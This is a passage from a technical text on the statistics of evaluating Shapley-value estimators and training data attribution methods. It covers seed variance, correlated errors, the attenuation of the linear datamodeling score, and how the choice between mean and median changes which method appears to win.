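Dividing the error by the size of the attributions makes sense when predictions differ only in scale. If one value function is ten times another, its attributions and estimation errors are also ten times as large, so the relative error is the same for both. The division then removes a difference between test points that has nothing to do with difficulty. When the errors do not shrink along with the attributions, the division adds variance. This may be why the mean rounding error on IRIS is about 22,000 times the median, although the estimator has no sampling error.

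The weights favour unremarkable predictions. The attributions add up to $v([n]) - v(\emptyset)$, the distance of the prediction from its baseline, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\|\phi\|^2 \ge \frac{\bigl(v([n])-v(\emptyset)\bigr)^2}{n}.$$

Attributions can therefore be close to zero only if the prediction is close to the baseline. In the bank example, the largest weights would go to applicants whose risk is about average, while an applicant with unusually high risk probably has more reason to want an explanation.

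The relative error can also look too favourable on predictions far from the baseline. The squared length of the attributions is the squared length of an equal split among the features plus the squared distance of the attributions from that split. The first part is the right-hand side of the inequality. Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP always get the sum of the attributions right, so they cannot make an error in this part.

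Suppose 100 features share a total of 10, and their attributions differ from an equal split by a squared distance of 0.01. An estimator that gives every feature exactly 0.1 has a relative squared error of 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, even though it doesn't show which features matter more. Dividing by the squared distance from the equal split instead would give an error of 1. In their proof, Musco and Witter first bound the error relative to this smaller quantity, then loosen the bound to use the full squared length.

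### Training seeds and test items in a language-model study

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured how the two kinds of repetition can differ in language models. They trained existing models further to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the training data. The 1,000 test questions stayed the same, and the models answered without random choices, so all the variation came from training.

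The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points and a range of 7.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from sampling these 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. The comparison is loose because a range and a margin of error are different measures. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, its standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation over seeds is about 2.5 times that.

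With these figures, the score from one training run has a total standard deviation of about $\sqrt{4.4^2+1.7^2}$, or 4.7 points. Doubling the number of questions would reduce it only to 4.6, while averaging two training runs would reduce it to about 3.6. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that reliably testing their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per configuration, and testing an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

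Three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Their calculation assumes a normal distribution, which fits poorly when two scores are nearly equal and the third is far below them. The ratio of two is therefore rough, and it comes from one model family. At the lower end of the interval, training would still contribute more variation than the choice of questions, but only about a third more.

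The seeds affected some questions more than others. On the logic questions, the weakest run scored 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two. In one model, changing the seed cut the share of true statements it recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting the other two types of logic question. This is an interaction in the sense of the formula, and it is not visible in an overall score.

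Seed variation also has to be judged against the size of the effect under study. The typical length of the models' written reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words across the same three seeds, a larger relative spread than that of the scores. But the original model typically wrote about 1,000 words, so three runs were enough to show that the training had shortened its reasoning.

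## When all test points share one training run

In training data attribution, the players are training examples instead of features. A method scores each training example by its effect on the model's output at one test point. For instance, the scores might estimate how much each of 50,000 labelled photographs changed the model's confidence that a new photograph shows a cat. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled or malicious training data. Measuring the effects directly would require retraining the model many times, so most practical methods estimate them from the gradients of one or a few trained models. A gradient describes how a small change in the model's parameters would change its output.

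These methods usually explain every test point with the same trained model. Adding test points doesn't average out the randomness of that one training run, just as it doesn't average out the randomness of a seed that all test points share.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing one example among thousands often changes the output less than a new training seed does, so researchers test attributions by removing many examples at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the usual test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It has four steps:

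1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data, and train five models on each.
2. For one test point, average the outputs of the five models from each subset.
3. Predict each of these 100 averages by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the averaged outputs, then average the correlations over 2,000 test points.

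The evaluation takes 500 training runs. For a small example, suppose there are four training examples, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with scores of 4, 2, 1 and −1 for some test point. We retrain on four subsets, then repeat the retraining with new seeds:

| Subset | Predicted | Output, first retraining | Output, second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b$ | 6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| $a, c$ | 5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| $b, d$ | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
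| $c, d$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Only the order matters, so the predictions and outputs can have different scales. With $M$ subsets and a difference of $d_j$ between the two ranks of subset $j$, the Spearman correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

In the first retraining, the top two subsets are in the wrong order, so the correlation is $1-12/60=0.8$. If a second test point had a correlation of 0.4, the LDS over both would be 0.6. In the second retraining, the first test point's correlation rises to 1, although the attributions are the same.

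### What the test points share

Four random choices affect an LDS: the training run of the model being explained, the method's own draws, the subsets, and the retraining seeds. The random projection that TRAK uses to compress gradients is an example of a method's own draws. All test points normally share all four choices, so in the small example, an unusual model trained on $\{a,c\}$ would supply an output for every test point.

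Suppose the errors at $T$ test points all have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum consists of $T$ variances and $T(T-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $T^2$ gives the variance of their average:

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1-\rho}{T}+\rho\right].$$

The last term, which corresponds to the seed variance in the crossed-design formula, does not depend on $T$. The table gives the variance as a fraction of $\sigma^2$:

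| Test points | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.01$ | $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

With a correlation of 0.1, even a million test points are worth no more than ten independent ones.

Much smaller correlations can matter when there are many test points. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan (2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths and tested every model on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. After four passes through the training data, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.56 percentage points. If errors on different images had been independent, it would have been 0.22. Since $(0.56/0.22)^2\approx 1+9{,}999\rho$, the average correlation $\rho$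 between errors on different images was only about 0.0005.

After 64 passes, the figures were 0.149 and 0.145 points, so almost no shared error remained. The quarter of runs that were most accurate on one half of the images beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points. Sharing a training run therefore doesn't always produce much shared error in accuracy. But Jordan found exceptions, such as when training was unstable or when the test data differed from the training data.

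Counting repetitions correctly is still important. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) averages ten sequences within each of two learner seeds and describes the results as two replications, not twenty.

### Why more retraining can raise the score

Noise in the retrained outputs makes the LDS less precise and also lowers it. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, separate the output at a test point into two parts:

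$$f(S,\xi)=F(S)+\varepsilon(S,\xi).$$

Here $F(S)$ is the expected output after training on subset $S$, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise from the training seed $\xi$. According to the paper, this noise is correlated across test points.

A good attribution method should predict $F(S)$, but an experiment only observes an average over $R$ retrainings. If the retraining seeds are independent of the attributions, the noise does not change the expected covariance between predictions and outputs. It does raise the variance of the outputs from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the ordinary (Pearson) correlation falls from $r$ to

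$$r_R=\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

Charles Spearman described this effect, known as attenuation, in the 1904 article that researchers also cite for his rank correlation. Vary and colleagues measured the noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and for two language models. One was BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task, and the other was GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia text. The last three columns use their median ratios to calculate how much of the noise-free correlation remains:

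| Data set | Median $\lambda$ | One retraining | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

With the usual five retrainings per subset on CIFAR-10, even perfect attributions would have a correlation of only about 0.77. Noise pulls the correlation towards zero at every test point, so adding test points makes the estimate more precise but leaves it too low.

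In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) saw scores rise with more retraining, so they used as many runs as they could. They retrained 100 times per subset for small regression tasks, 20 times for CIFAR-10 and five times for most text tasks. Park and colleagues used five for CIFAR-10. By the formula, identical attributions would score about 20% higher with 20 retrainings than with five, so LDS values from different papers are not directly comparable.

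Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, call the error from retraining irreducible and give it as one reason why their highest LDS on ImageNet was only about 0.21. The error is irreducible if the goal is to predict the output of a single training run, because no attribution method can predict that run's noise. If the goal is instead to predict the average output over seeds, more retraining reduces the error, and a statistical correction can remove most of its effect on the LDS.

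### Correcting for noise with two retrainings

Vary and colleagues' correction needs at least two retrainings per subset. Models trained on the same subset differ only because of noise, so the variance between them estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The algorithm averages this variance over all subsets, divides it by $R$ and subtracts the result from the variance of the subset means. It then recalculates the correlation with the corrected variance.

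Suppose the means of two retrainings per subset have a variance of 1.0 across subsets, and the average variance within a subset is 0.8. The estimated signal variance is $1.0-0.8/2=0.6$, so the correction raises a measured correlation of 0.40 to $0.40/\sqrt{0.6}=0.52$. The correction takes less computation than averaging the noise away, because it needs only one noise variance, estimated from all the subsets together.

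The correction also changes how to divide the computing budget. With $N$ training runs in total and $R$ per subset, there are $N/R$ subsets. For ordinary averaging, they prove that the typical error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{R}{N}}+\frac{\lambda}{R}.$$

More retrainings per subset reduce the second term, which comes from noise, but increase the first, because the same number of training runs covers fewer subsets. The best choice of $R$ is proportional to $\lambda^{2/3}N^{1/3}$, and the error then shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$. With the correction, $R$ can stay fixed at two or more while the error shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many training runs with ordinary averaging and four times as many with the correction.

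For 1,000 training runs, this favours two retrainings on each of 500 subsets over five on each of 200. Very noisy outputs justify slightly more retrainings per subset. The bound in their proof is smallest when the number of retrainings per subset, $R$, is close to $\lambda$, which is about three for CIFAR-10, but the bound is less than 4% higher with two.

They tested the method on banks of retrained models. The CIFAR-10 bank contains 300 subsets with 40 retrainings each, 12,000 models in all, and the two language-model banks contain 8,000 models each. They calculated reference scores from some of the seeds and tested the estimators on others. Ordinary scores levelled off near the values the attenuation formula predicts, while corrected scores kept improving with more computation. On CIFAR-10, correcting scores with two retrainings left much less bias than averaging ordinary scores over 20.

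The same noise estimate can reproduce the standard five-seed score, including its attenuation, which helps when comparing a new method with older papers. Two retrainings per subset were enough for this, and matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed averaging with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs.

The evidence is good but not completely independent of the method. The reference scores for noise-free LDS use the same correction, so an error common to the reference and the estimate would not show up. To convert the corrected Pearson correlation $r$ to a Spearman correlation, they use

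$$\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2},$$

which assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian. Across 220 settings, the average discrepancy from the Gaussian prediction stayed below 0.006, even though the outputs on WikiText-2 were clearly not Gaussian. In practice, they also never reduce the observed variance by more than three quarters. This prevents extreme corrections, but test points with $\lambda/R$ above 3 keep some of their attenuation.

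### Too few subsets

A small number of subsets also biases the score. The sample Spearman correlation is on average closer to zero than the true one, and its bias is

$$\frac{3(\tau-\rho_s)}{M+1},$$

where $\rho_s$ is the true Spearman correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For Gaussian data with a Spearman correlation of 0.48, $\tau$ is 0.33. The bias is then −0.09 with four subsets but only −0.004 with 100, so the usual protocol has little to fear from it.

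Combining the sample Spearman and Kendall correlations removes the bias. In the small example, these are 0.8 and 2/3 for the first retraining, and the corrected estimate is 1. That is too high for a ranking with an error in it, but the estimate is guaranteed to be correct only on average over many draws of subsets.

With this correction, Vary and colleagues estimated the CIFAR-10 score from four subsets with a typical error of 3.2%. With 32 subsets, the corrected estimate was as accurate as the ordinary estimate with 96. However, they averaged the results of 40 retrainings per subset in this test, so four subsets still required 160 training runs.

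The result also limits how much error the test points can share through the choice of subsets. For one test point, four subsets give a correlation that is typically wrong by around 0.5. The average over 2,000 test points had an error of 3.2% of the score, which is at most 0.032 because a correlation cannot exceed 1. By the formula for correlated errors, the correlation between the errors at different test points must have been well below 0.01. Perhaps different photographs depend on different training examples, so the error a subset causes for one photograph is nearly unrelated to the error it causes for another. In this experiment bias mattered more than shared variance, but the attribution models and retraining seeds were fixed, so the experiment does not measure the error those choices cause.

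### What the error bars include

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) measured two sources of randomness separately in *dattri*, a paper on a software library for data attribution. They used a small network for handwritten digits and a larger one for photographs of cats and dogs. First they trained the models being explained with five different seeds and evaluated the attributions on the same subsets. Then they kept those models fixed and used five independent sets of subsets. The standard errors were small in both experiments, except for methods whose LDS was close to zero.

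This is useful evidence that an LDS is repeatable, but it has limits. The second experiment mixes the choice of subsets with retraining noise, because new subsets need new models. Neither experiment varies both sources together, so an interaction between them would not be detected. The error bars show the standard error of a mean over five repetitions, so the standard deviation of a single evaluation is about $\sqrt5$, or 2.2, times as large.

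The library's benchmark trains one model on each of 50 subsets, so attenuation is strongest. If the noise were as large as on CIFAR-10, the score would be about half its noise-free value. The scores from five sets of subsets could agree closely and still all be too low by the same proportion.

Bae and colleagues use 100 subsets and up to 2,000 test points, and report a 95% bootstrap interval computed by resampling the subsets. This is the right choice when test points share errors, because it keeps the outputs of each subset's retrained models together across all test points. Resampling only the test points would treat their errors as independent and make the interval too narrow.

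But the interval does not include variation between training runs of the model being explained. In the single-model comparisons, every attribution method uses the same run and the bootstrap never replaces it, so part of a method's lead could depend on that run. Repeating the attribution with several training seeds, as Deng and colleagues did, would measure this dependence. The interval is also built around the attenuated score, so a narrow interval can still miss the noise-free score.

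### Averaging scores and averaging results

A researcher with ten trained models can average either the attribution scores or the LDS values. Averaging the attribution scores over the models before calculating one LDS creates a new estimator, which is usually more accurate than the one-model estimator but always takes more compute. Calculating an LDS for each model and averaging the ten results measures the one-model estimator more precisely but does not improve it.

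Let $c$ be the noise-to-signal ratio of one model's attributions, defined in the same way as $\lambda$. Vary and colleagues show that averaging the scores over $E$ models gives a correlation of approximately

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+c/E}},$$

where $r$ is now the correlation for noise-free attributions. If $r=0.6$ and $c=3$, the two kinds of averaging give very different results:

| Procedure | Expected correlation |
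|---|---|
| One model | 0.30 |
| Average of ten one-model results | 0.30, with a smaller standard error |
| One result from scores averaged over ten models | 0.53 |

The ratio $c$ is closely related to the relative squared error from the first section. For subsets of a fixed size, if we subtract the average score from each score, the variance of a sum of scores is proportional to the squared length of the resulting list. So $c$ is the expected squared distance of one model's scores from the method's long-run average, divided by the squared length of that average. It excludes bias, which lowers $r$ instead.

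Bae and colleagues found that averaging scores over ten models gave large improvements, especially for TRAK, influence functions and their own method, SOURCE. Influence functions estimate the effect of changing one example's weight in training, and SOURCE follows that effect through successive stages of training. On models that were undertrained or trained on two datasets in succession, SOURCE using one model typically beat competing methods using ten. One-model and ten-model versions need to be labelled when they appear in the same table, because the number of models can matter as much as the method.

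Computing time rises almost in proportion to the number of models. On the cat-and-dog task, Deng and colleagues ran TRAK in 37 seconds with one model, 316 with ten and 1,549 with 50. A small experiment can show whether adding models is worth the extra time. Vary and colleagues estimated $c$ from the differences between separate attribution models and used it to predict the LDS of larger groups. Two models were usually enough to predict the score to within 0.008, although a noisier version of TRAK needed five on CIFAR-10.

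### When individual scores change

A stable LDS does not imply stable attributions, because attributions from two models can have the same LDS but differ on which training examples matter. In the example with $c=3$, each model's predictions have an expected correlation of 0.30 with the retrained outputs, but the predictions from two separate models have a correlation of only $1/(1+c)=0.25$ with each other.

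Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, show that a small change in data order can change an individual score. They trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of the first two examples of one class. Existing methods gave one of these examples a high influence when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Someone cleaning the data might therefore keep or delete the example depending on which run they used.

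f-INE compares two distributions collected during training. One contains the similarities between the test point's gradient and the gradients of random batches that include a given training example, and the other uses batches without it. The easier it is to tell the distributions apart, the larger the example's influence. LESS, the comparison method, averages gradient similarities instead.

f-INE and LESS were tested on the language model Llama-3.1-8B after 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden and 50 biased against abortion were added to its training data. For each training example, the standard deviation of its influence over three training seeds was divided by the absolute value of its mean. Averaged over all examples, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. f-INE also placed more than 60% of the biased Biden instructions in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44%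 for LESS.

The better detection rate is more convincing than the ratio. The ratio is computed from only three seeds, and dividing by the mean makes it very large for examples with almost no influence. f-INE also tries many thresholds for separating the distributions and uses the largest influence it finds. This may keep its scores away from zero, which would lower the ratio without making the scores more reliable.

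Whether a method appears to work can also change between draws. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examines which of a model's practice attempts taught it a behaviour. Three training runs with identical settings all produced the behaviour, but with strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. For one model, an attribution measure separated two groups of attempts with an AUC of 0.624, where 0.5 is chance. On a new set of attempts from the same model, the AUC was 0.526, with an interval that included 0.5. The measure succeeded on the first set and failed on the second, but this alone does not prove that the two AUCs differ by more than chance.

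Even with unlimited training runs, an average may not show which example matters more. Panda and colleagues compare an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points with one whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. Both have a mean effect of 0.1 points. Someone who retrains once will probably benefit only from removing the first, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from removing the second.

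The LDS cannot distinguish these cases because it compares attributions with average outputs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting how the training data change the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. Their approach can identify examples that change this distribution drastically but barely change its mean.

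## Whether the choice of summary changes which method wins

Three papers publish both the mean and the quartiles of the same errors, so a reader can check whether the choice of summary changes which method wins. They cover Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter), Regression MSR (Witter and colleagues) and OddSHAP (Fumagalli and colleagues). The mean and the median nearly always favour the same method when one is much better than the other. They often disagree when two methods are close, though chance could explain many of these disagreements. The ratios and counts below are new calculations from the published tables, except for the papers' own headline figures.

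### The same winner by different margins

Musco and Witter's main table compares estimators at a budget of $10n$. Leverage SHAP and the optimised Kernel SHAP tie on IRIS, where both evaluate every subset. On the other seven data sets, Leverage SHAP has the lower mean and the lower value of all three quartiles, which makes 28 comparisons without an exception. Its margin depends on the summary:

| Data set | Ratio of means | Ratio of medians |
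|---|---|---|
| California | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| Diabetes | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Adult | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Correlated | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Independent | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| NHANES | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Communities | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Each ratio is the optimised Kernel SHAP's error divided by Leverage SHAP's. On Adult, a paper could truthfully report that Leverage SHAP has an advantage of 2.5 or 4.8 times, depending on the summary it used.

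The gap between the two figures comes from skew. Let $s$ be a method's mean error divided by its median error. Then for any two methods A and B,

$$\frac{\text{mean}_B}{\text{mean}_A}=\frac{\text{median}_B}{\text{median}_A}\cdot\frac{s_B}{s_A}.$$

On Adult, $s$ is 4.1 for Leverage SHAP and 2.1 for the optimised Kernel SHAP, so the advantage by mean is about half the advantage by median. If method A has the lower median, method B has the lower mean only if the ratio of A's $s$ to B's is larger than the ratio of B's median to A's. A 1.3-fold lead by median is therefore much easier to overturn than a 4.8-fold lead.

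The same effect can make a large reported improvement much larger. An earlier version of the Regression MSR paper says that Tree MSR, which fits decision trees, has 215 times less error than the best previous estimator of general probabilistic values. That figure is a ratio of means, and the ratio of medians in the same table is about 930.

### Where the mean and the median disagree

Each row of the next table shows two methods whose ranking reverses when the summary changes. The figures from Witter and colleagues come from the earlier version of their paper.

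| Source | Data set | Lower median | Lower mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fumagalli and colleagues | Crime | Leverage SHAP, by 1.33 times | Regression MSR, by 1.34 times |
| Fumagalli and colleagues | ViT16 | OddSHAP, by 1.03 times | Regression MSR, by 1.3 times |
| Witter and colleagues | Forest Fires | Leverage SHAP, by 1.6 times | Tree MSR, by 2.6 times |
| Witter and colleagues | NHANES | Permutation SHAP, by 1.3 times | Leverage SHAP, by 1.2 times |
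| Witter and colleagues | Breast Cancer | Permutation SHAP, by 1.04 times | Leverage SHAP, by 1.6 times |
| Musco and Witter | Adult | Permutation SHAP, by 1.7 times | Optimised Kernel SHAP, by 1.3 times |

Permutation SHAP is the SHAP library's version of permutation sampling, and ViT16 is the image classifier with 16 patches.

On Crime, Leverage SHAP has a median error of 0.27 and a mean of 0.75, while Regression MSR has a median of 0.36 and a mean of 0.56. Leverage SHAP is therefore better on a typical prediction but worse on the difficult ones. The published quartiles limit how much the 22 smallest of the 30 errors can contribute to each mean. The eight largest make up the rest, so they must average at least 1.8 for Leverage SHAP and at most 1.6 for Regression MSR.

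This also happens within a single paper. Fumagalli and colleagues report means in their main table and medians in their main figure. At one budget on Crime, Regression MSR beats Leverage SHAP on the mean but loses to it on the median. Their own method, OddSHAP, beats Regression MSR on Crime by a factor of 4.3 on both summaries.

Forest Fires is the most extreme case. The errors below are in millionths:

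| Estimator | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tree MSR | 14.5 | 3.55 |
| Kernel SHAP | 29.8 | 3.05 |
| Linear MSR | 30.7 | 2.75 |
| Leverage SHAP | 37.1 | 2.22 |
| Permutation SHAP | 125 | 4.83 |

The median ranks the first four estimators in the reverse order of the mean. Leverage SHAP has lower error than Tree MSR at all three quartiles, but its mean error is 2.6 times as high because the worst quarter of its runs contributes more than nine tenths of that mean. A likely reason is that Leverage SHAP fits a linear function, which would produce large errors on a few predictions with strong interactions between features, while a tree model can fit those interactions but adds some noise on easy predictions.

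On NHANES, the first quartile is $1.6\times10^{-16}$ for Kernel SHAP, Permutation SHAP and Leverage SHAP, which is rounding error. All three are exact when features don't interact, so at least a quarter of the runs probably explained predictions without interactions. The third quartiles are above $2\times10^{-5}$. The median falls somewhere in the rise between these two levels, as Kernel SHAP's does on IRIS, so a 1.3-fold difference between two medians means little.

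If every error of one method is smaller than every error of another, no choice of summary can change which method wins. A guaranteed limit on the error can sometimes establish this. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) gives such a limit for models whose value function is a sum of products with one factor per feature. Its method calculates in advance how many points it must evaluate to keep every attribution within a chosen distance of the truth. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the worst error in the main test was $7.9\times10^{-9}$, so readers don't need a mean or a median of the errors. The choice of summary still matters for the number of points and the running time, which have no such limit. *QuadraSHAP* plots the number of points as a median over 100 explanations, and gives running times for its largest models as a mean across patients of each patient's median.

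### How often the winner changes

In Fumagalli and colleagues' full table, ranking by the mean instead of the median changes the winner in seven of the 292 pairs of methods that ran on the same value function. Counting only the striking cases would therefore exaggerate the problem. The 292 pairs exclude the corrected version of FFD-RD, whose quartiles are all identical.

In all seven contests, the two means differ by less than 35%. Only 17 contests in the table are that close, and the choice of summary changed the winner in seven of them and in none of the other 275.

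Reversals are more common in the earlier table from Witter and colleagues, which has 15 among 80 pairs, six of them on Forest Fires. That table has only five estimators, and two of them, Leverage SHAP and Linear MSR, fit nearly the same regression, so more of its comparisons are close.

### One number for eight data sets

Headline figures usually combine several data sets, which adds another choice of summary. In the earlier version, Witter and colleagues say that Tree MSR's error is 2.6 times lower than Leverage SHAP's at a budget of $40n$. They average the eight mean errors of each method and divide one average by the other. The eight separate ratios are very unequal:

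| Data set | Leverage SHAP's mean error ÷ Tree MSR's |
|---|---|
| NHANES | 145 |
| Adult | 20 |
| Bike Sharing | 3.1 |
| Forest Fires | 2.6 |
| Communities | 1.5 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.0 |
| Independent | 0.65 |
| Real Estate | 0.13 |

Tree MSR has a larger error than Leverage SHAP on two data sets, and on Real Estate its error is more than seven times as large. Neither that result nor Tree MSR's far smaller error on NHANES affects the headline figure of 2.6, because the errors on both data sets are tiny. The figure would still be 2.6 if Tree MSR had only matched Leverage SHAP on NHANES. Bike Sharing, the hardest data set for both methods, accounts for 70% of Leverage SHAP's total error and 59% of Tree MSR's.

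Even relative errors differ this much between data sets, because they are larger for a model with strong interactions than for a nearly linear one.

Other ways of combining the same eight data sets give very different figures:

| Calculation | Tree MSR's advantage |
|---|---|
| Ratio of the average mean errors (the paper's figure) | 2.6 |
| Ratio of the average median errors | 2.3 |
| Median of the eight ratios | 2.0 |
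| Geometric mean of the eight ratios | 2.7 |
| Geometric mean without NHANES | 1.5 |
| Arithmetic average of the eight ratios | 22 |

The geometric mean depends heavily on NHANES, where both methods are accurate enough for any practical use. The last row is the least trustworthy, because taking the same average of the inverted ratios makes Tree MSR look 40% worse.

Musco and Witter's 50% reduction comes from averaging 38 ratios of mean errors, one for each combination of data set and budget without a tie. Each ratio divides Leverage SHAP's error by the optimised Kernel SHAP's, and the average is 0.50. Inverting the ratios gives an average of 3.3, which suggests a reduction of 70%. The geometric mean is 0.42 before inversion and gives a reduction of 58% either way. Leverage SHAP has the lower mean error in all 38 comparisons, so the choice of average affects only the size of its advantage.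 California contributes most to the differences between these figures, with ratios between 0.05 and 0.09 before inversion.

### Average ranks

Fumagalli and colleagues combine their eight value functions with average ranks. They rank the estimators on each one and average the positions:

| Estimator | Average rank by mean | Average rank by median |
|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| Regression MSR | 2.62 | 2.88 |
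| Leverage SHAP | 3.25 | 3.38 |

These three are in the same order under both summaries. Like the geometric mean, ranks prevent one hard data set, here Crime, from determining the result.

A drawback of ranks is that they ignore the size of a win. OddSHAP ranks one place below Regression MSR on ViT16, where OddSHAP's mean error is 1.3 times as large, and one place above it on Crime, where Regression MSR's mean error is 4.3 times as large. Averaging the ranks cancels these two results out, despite the difference in size.

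A method's rank also depends on which other methods it is compared with. The average rank of the corrected FFD-RD varies between 7.5 and 9.5 across summaries only because the other methods' errors change. This average covers only the two value functions for which the table includes a result for the corrected FFD-RD.

Missing results can also hide a difference between methods. PolySHAP, which fits a polynomial instead of a linear function, has results for only four of the eight value functions. Its average rank by mean error is 3.25, the same as Leverage SHAP's over all eight. On the four they share, Leverage SHAP's average rank is 3.75, so PolySHAP is ahead, even though Leverage SHAP has the lower mean error on three of them. On the fourth, Estate, PolySHAP's mean error is about 1,000 times lower, and four other methods rank between the two.

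The choice between mean and median can matter more when methods are compared by average rank than by average error. In the earlier table from Witter and colleagues, Tree MSR's average rank among the five estimators is 1.8 by mean error, and Leverage SHAP's is 2.6. By median error, the ranks are almost tied at 2.1 and 2.3, although Leverage SHAP's average median error is still 2.3 times Tree MSR's.

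### Whether the reversals are real

A reversal in a table can mean that one method really is better on typical runs and worse on bad ones. It can also be noise. Suppose two methods have exactly the same error distribution. In any finite experiment the sample means will favour one of them and the sample medians will favour one of them, and the two won't always agree. With many independent runs, the chance that they disagree is

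$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi},\qquad r=\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-m|}{\sigma},$$

where $X$ is the error of one run, $m$ its median and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The number $r$ is the correlation between the sample mean and the sample median. For squared Gaussian errors with a single direction, $r$ is 0.61 and the two summaries disagree 29% of the time. With many equal directions, $r$ rises to 0.80 and they disagree 21% of the time. Heavier tails lower $r$ and push the share towards a half.

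The formula doesn't depend on the number of runs, because more runs shrink both differences at the same rate. Two equally good methods therefore produce reversals just as often with 10,000 runs as with 100. Seven reversals in 17 close contests (41%) is somewhat more than 29%, but the tails are heavy in places and the contests share methods and test points, so chance could account for most of the seven.

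Musco and Witter's appendix includes a variant of Leverage SHAP that chooses the number of subsets of each size at random instead of fixing it. The two versions are nearly the same estimator, and over 100 runs their mean errors differ by at most 16% and their median errors by at most 10%. But on four of the seven data sets without ties, the version with the lower mean error has the higher median error.

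In the same appendix, Permutation SHAP has a lower median but a higher mean than the optimised Kernel SHAP on Diabetes, Adult, Correlated and Independent. On all except Adult, the means differ by 8% or less, which is no more than the two versions of Leverage SHAP differ by chance, so these three are better described as ties by mean. Permutation SHAP still has a fairly clear win by median on Independent, where its median is 1.4 times lower.

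Adult is a stronger case, because Permutation SHAP wins on all three quartiles but loses on the mean. By the same calculation as for Crime, the worst quarter of Permutation SHAP's runs has an average error of at least 0.042, compared with at most 0.034 for the optimised Kernel SHAP.

The difference in shape between these two methods is also more consistent than any single reversal. Permutation SHAP's mean is a larger multiple of its median on all seven data sets. If neither method were more skewed than the other, the chance of the same method having the larger ratio on all seven would be 1 in 64. For the two versions of Leverage SHAP, the split is four to three. Permutation SHAP may be more skewed because a budget of $10n$ allows only about ten orders of the players, so one unlucky order has a large effect on the estimate.

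The reversal on Crime is less certain because it rests on only 30 predictions. With so few, a 95% interval for the median covers most of the interquartile range, and the two methods' ranges overlap. The gap between the two means is also uncertain. It is 0.19, and the published quartiles imply a standard error of at least 0.12 for Leverage SHAP's mean. A single very bad explanation could account for the whole gap, which totals 5.7 units of squared error over the 30 predictions.

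Paired errors could settle the question, since both methods explain predictions from the same model. A sign test treats each prediction as a coin toss. For the test to reject the hypothesis that the methods are evenly matched at the 5% level, Leverage SHAP would need the smaller error on at least 21 of the 30 predictions. The table is compatible with anywhere from 7 to 29 wins. A file with 30 errors per method would give the exact count.

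### Two versions of one paper

Witter and colleagues report at least ten runs for every table and figure, but the exact number for each table is unclear. In the earlier version, the figure that accompanies the Shapley table averages 100 runs, and they describe the table as the same experiment at one budget, so 100 is more likely than ten. With only ten runs, the reversals on NHANES and Breast Cancer would be very weak evidence.

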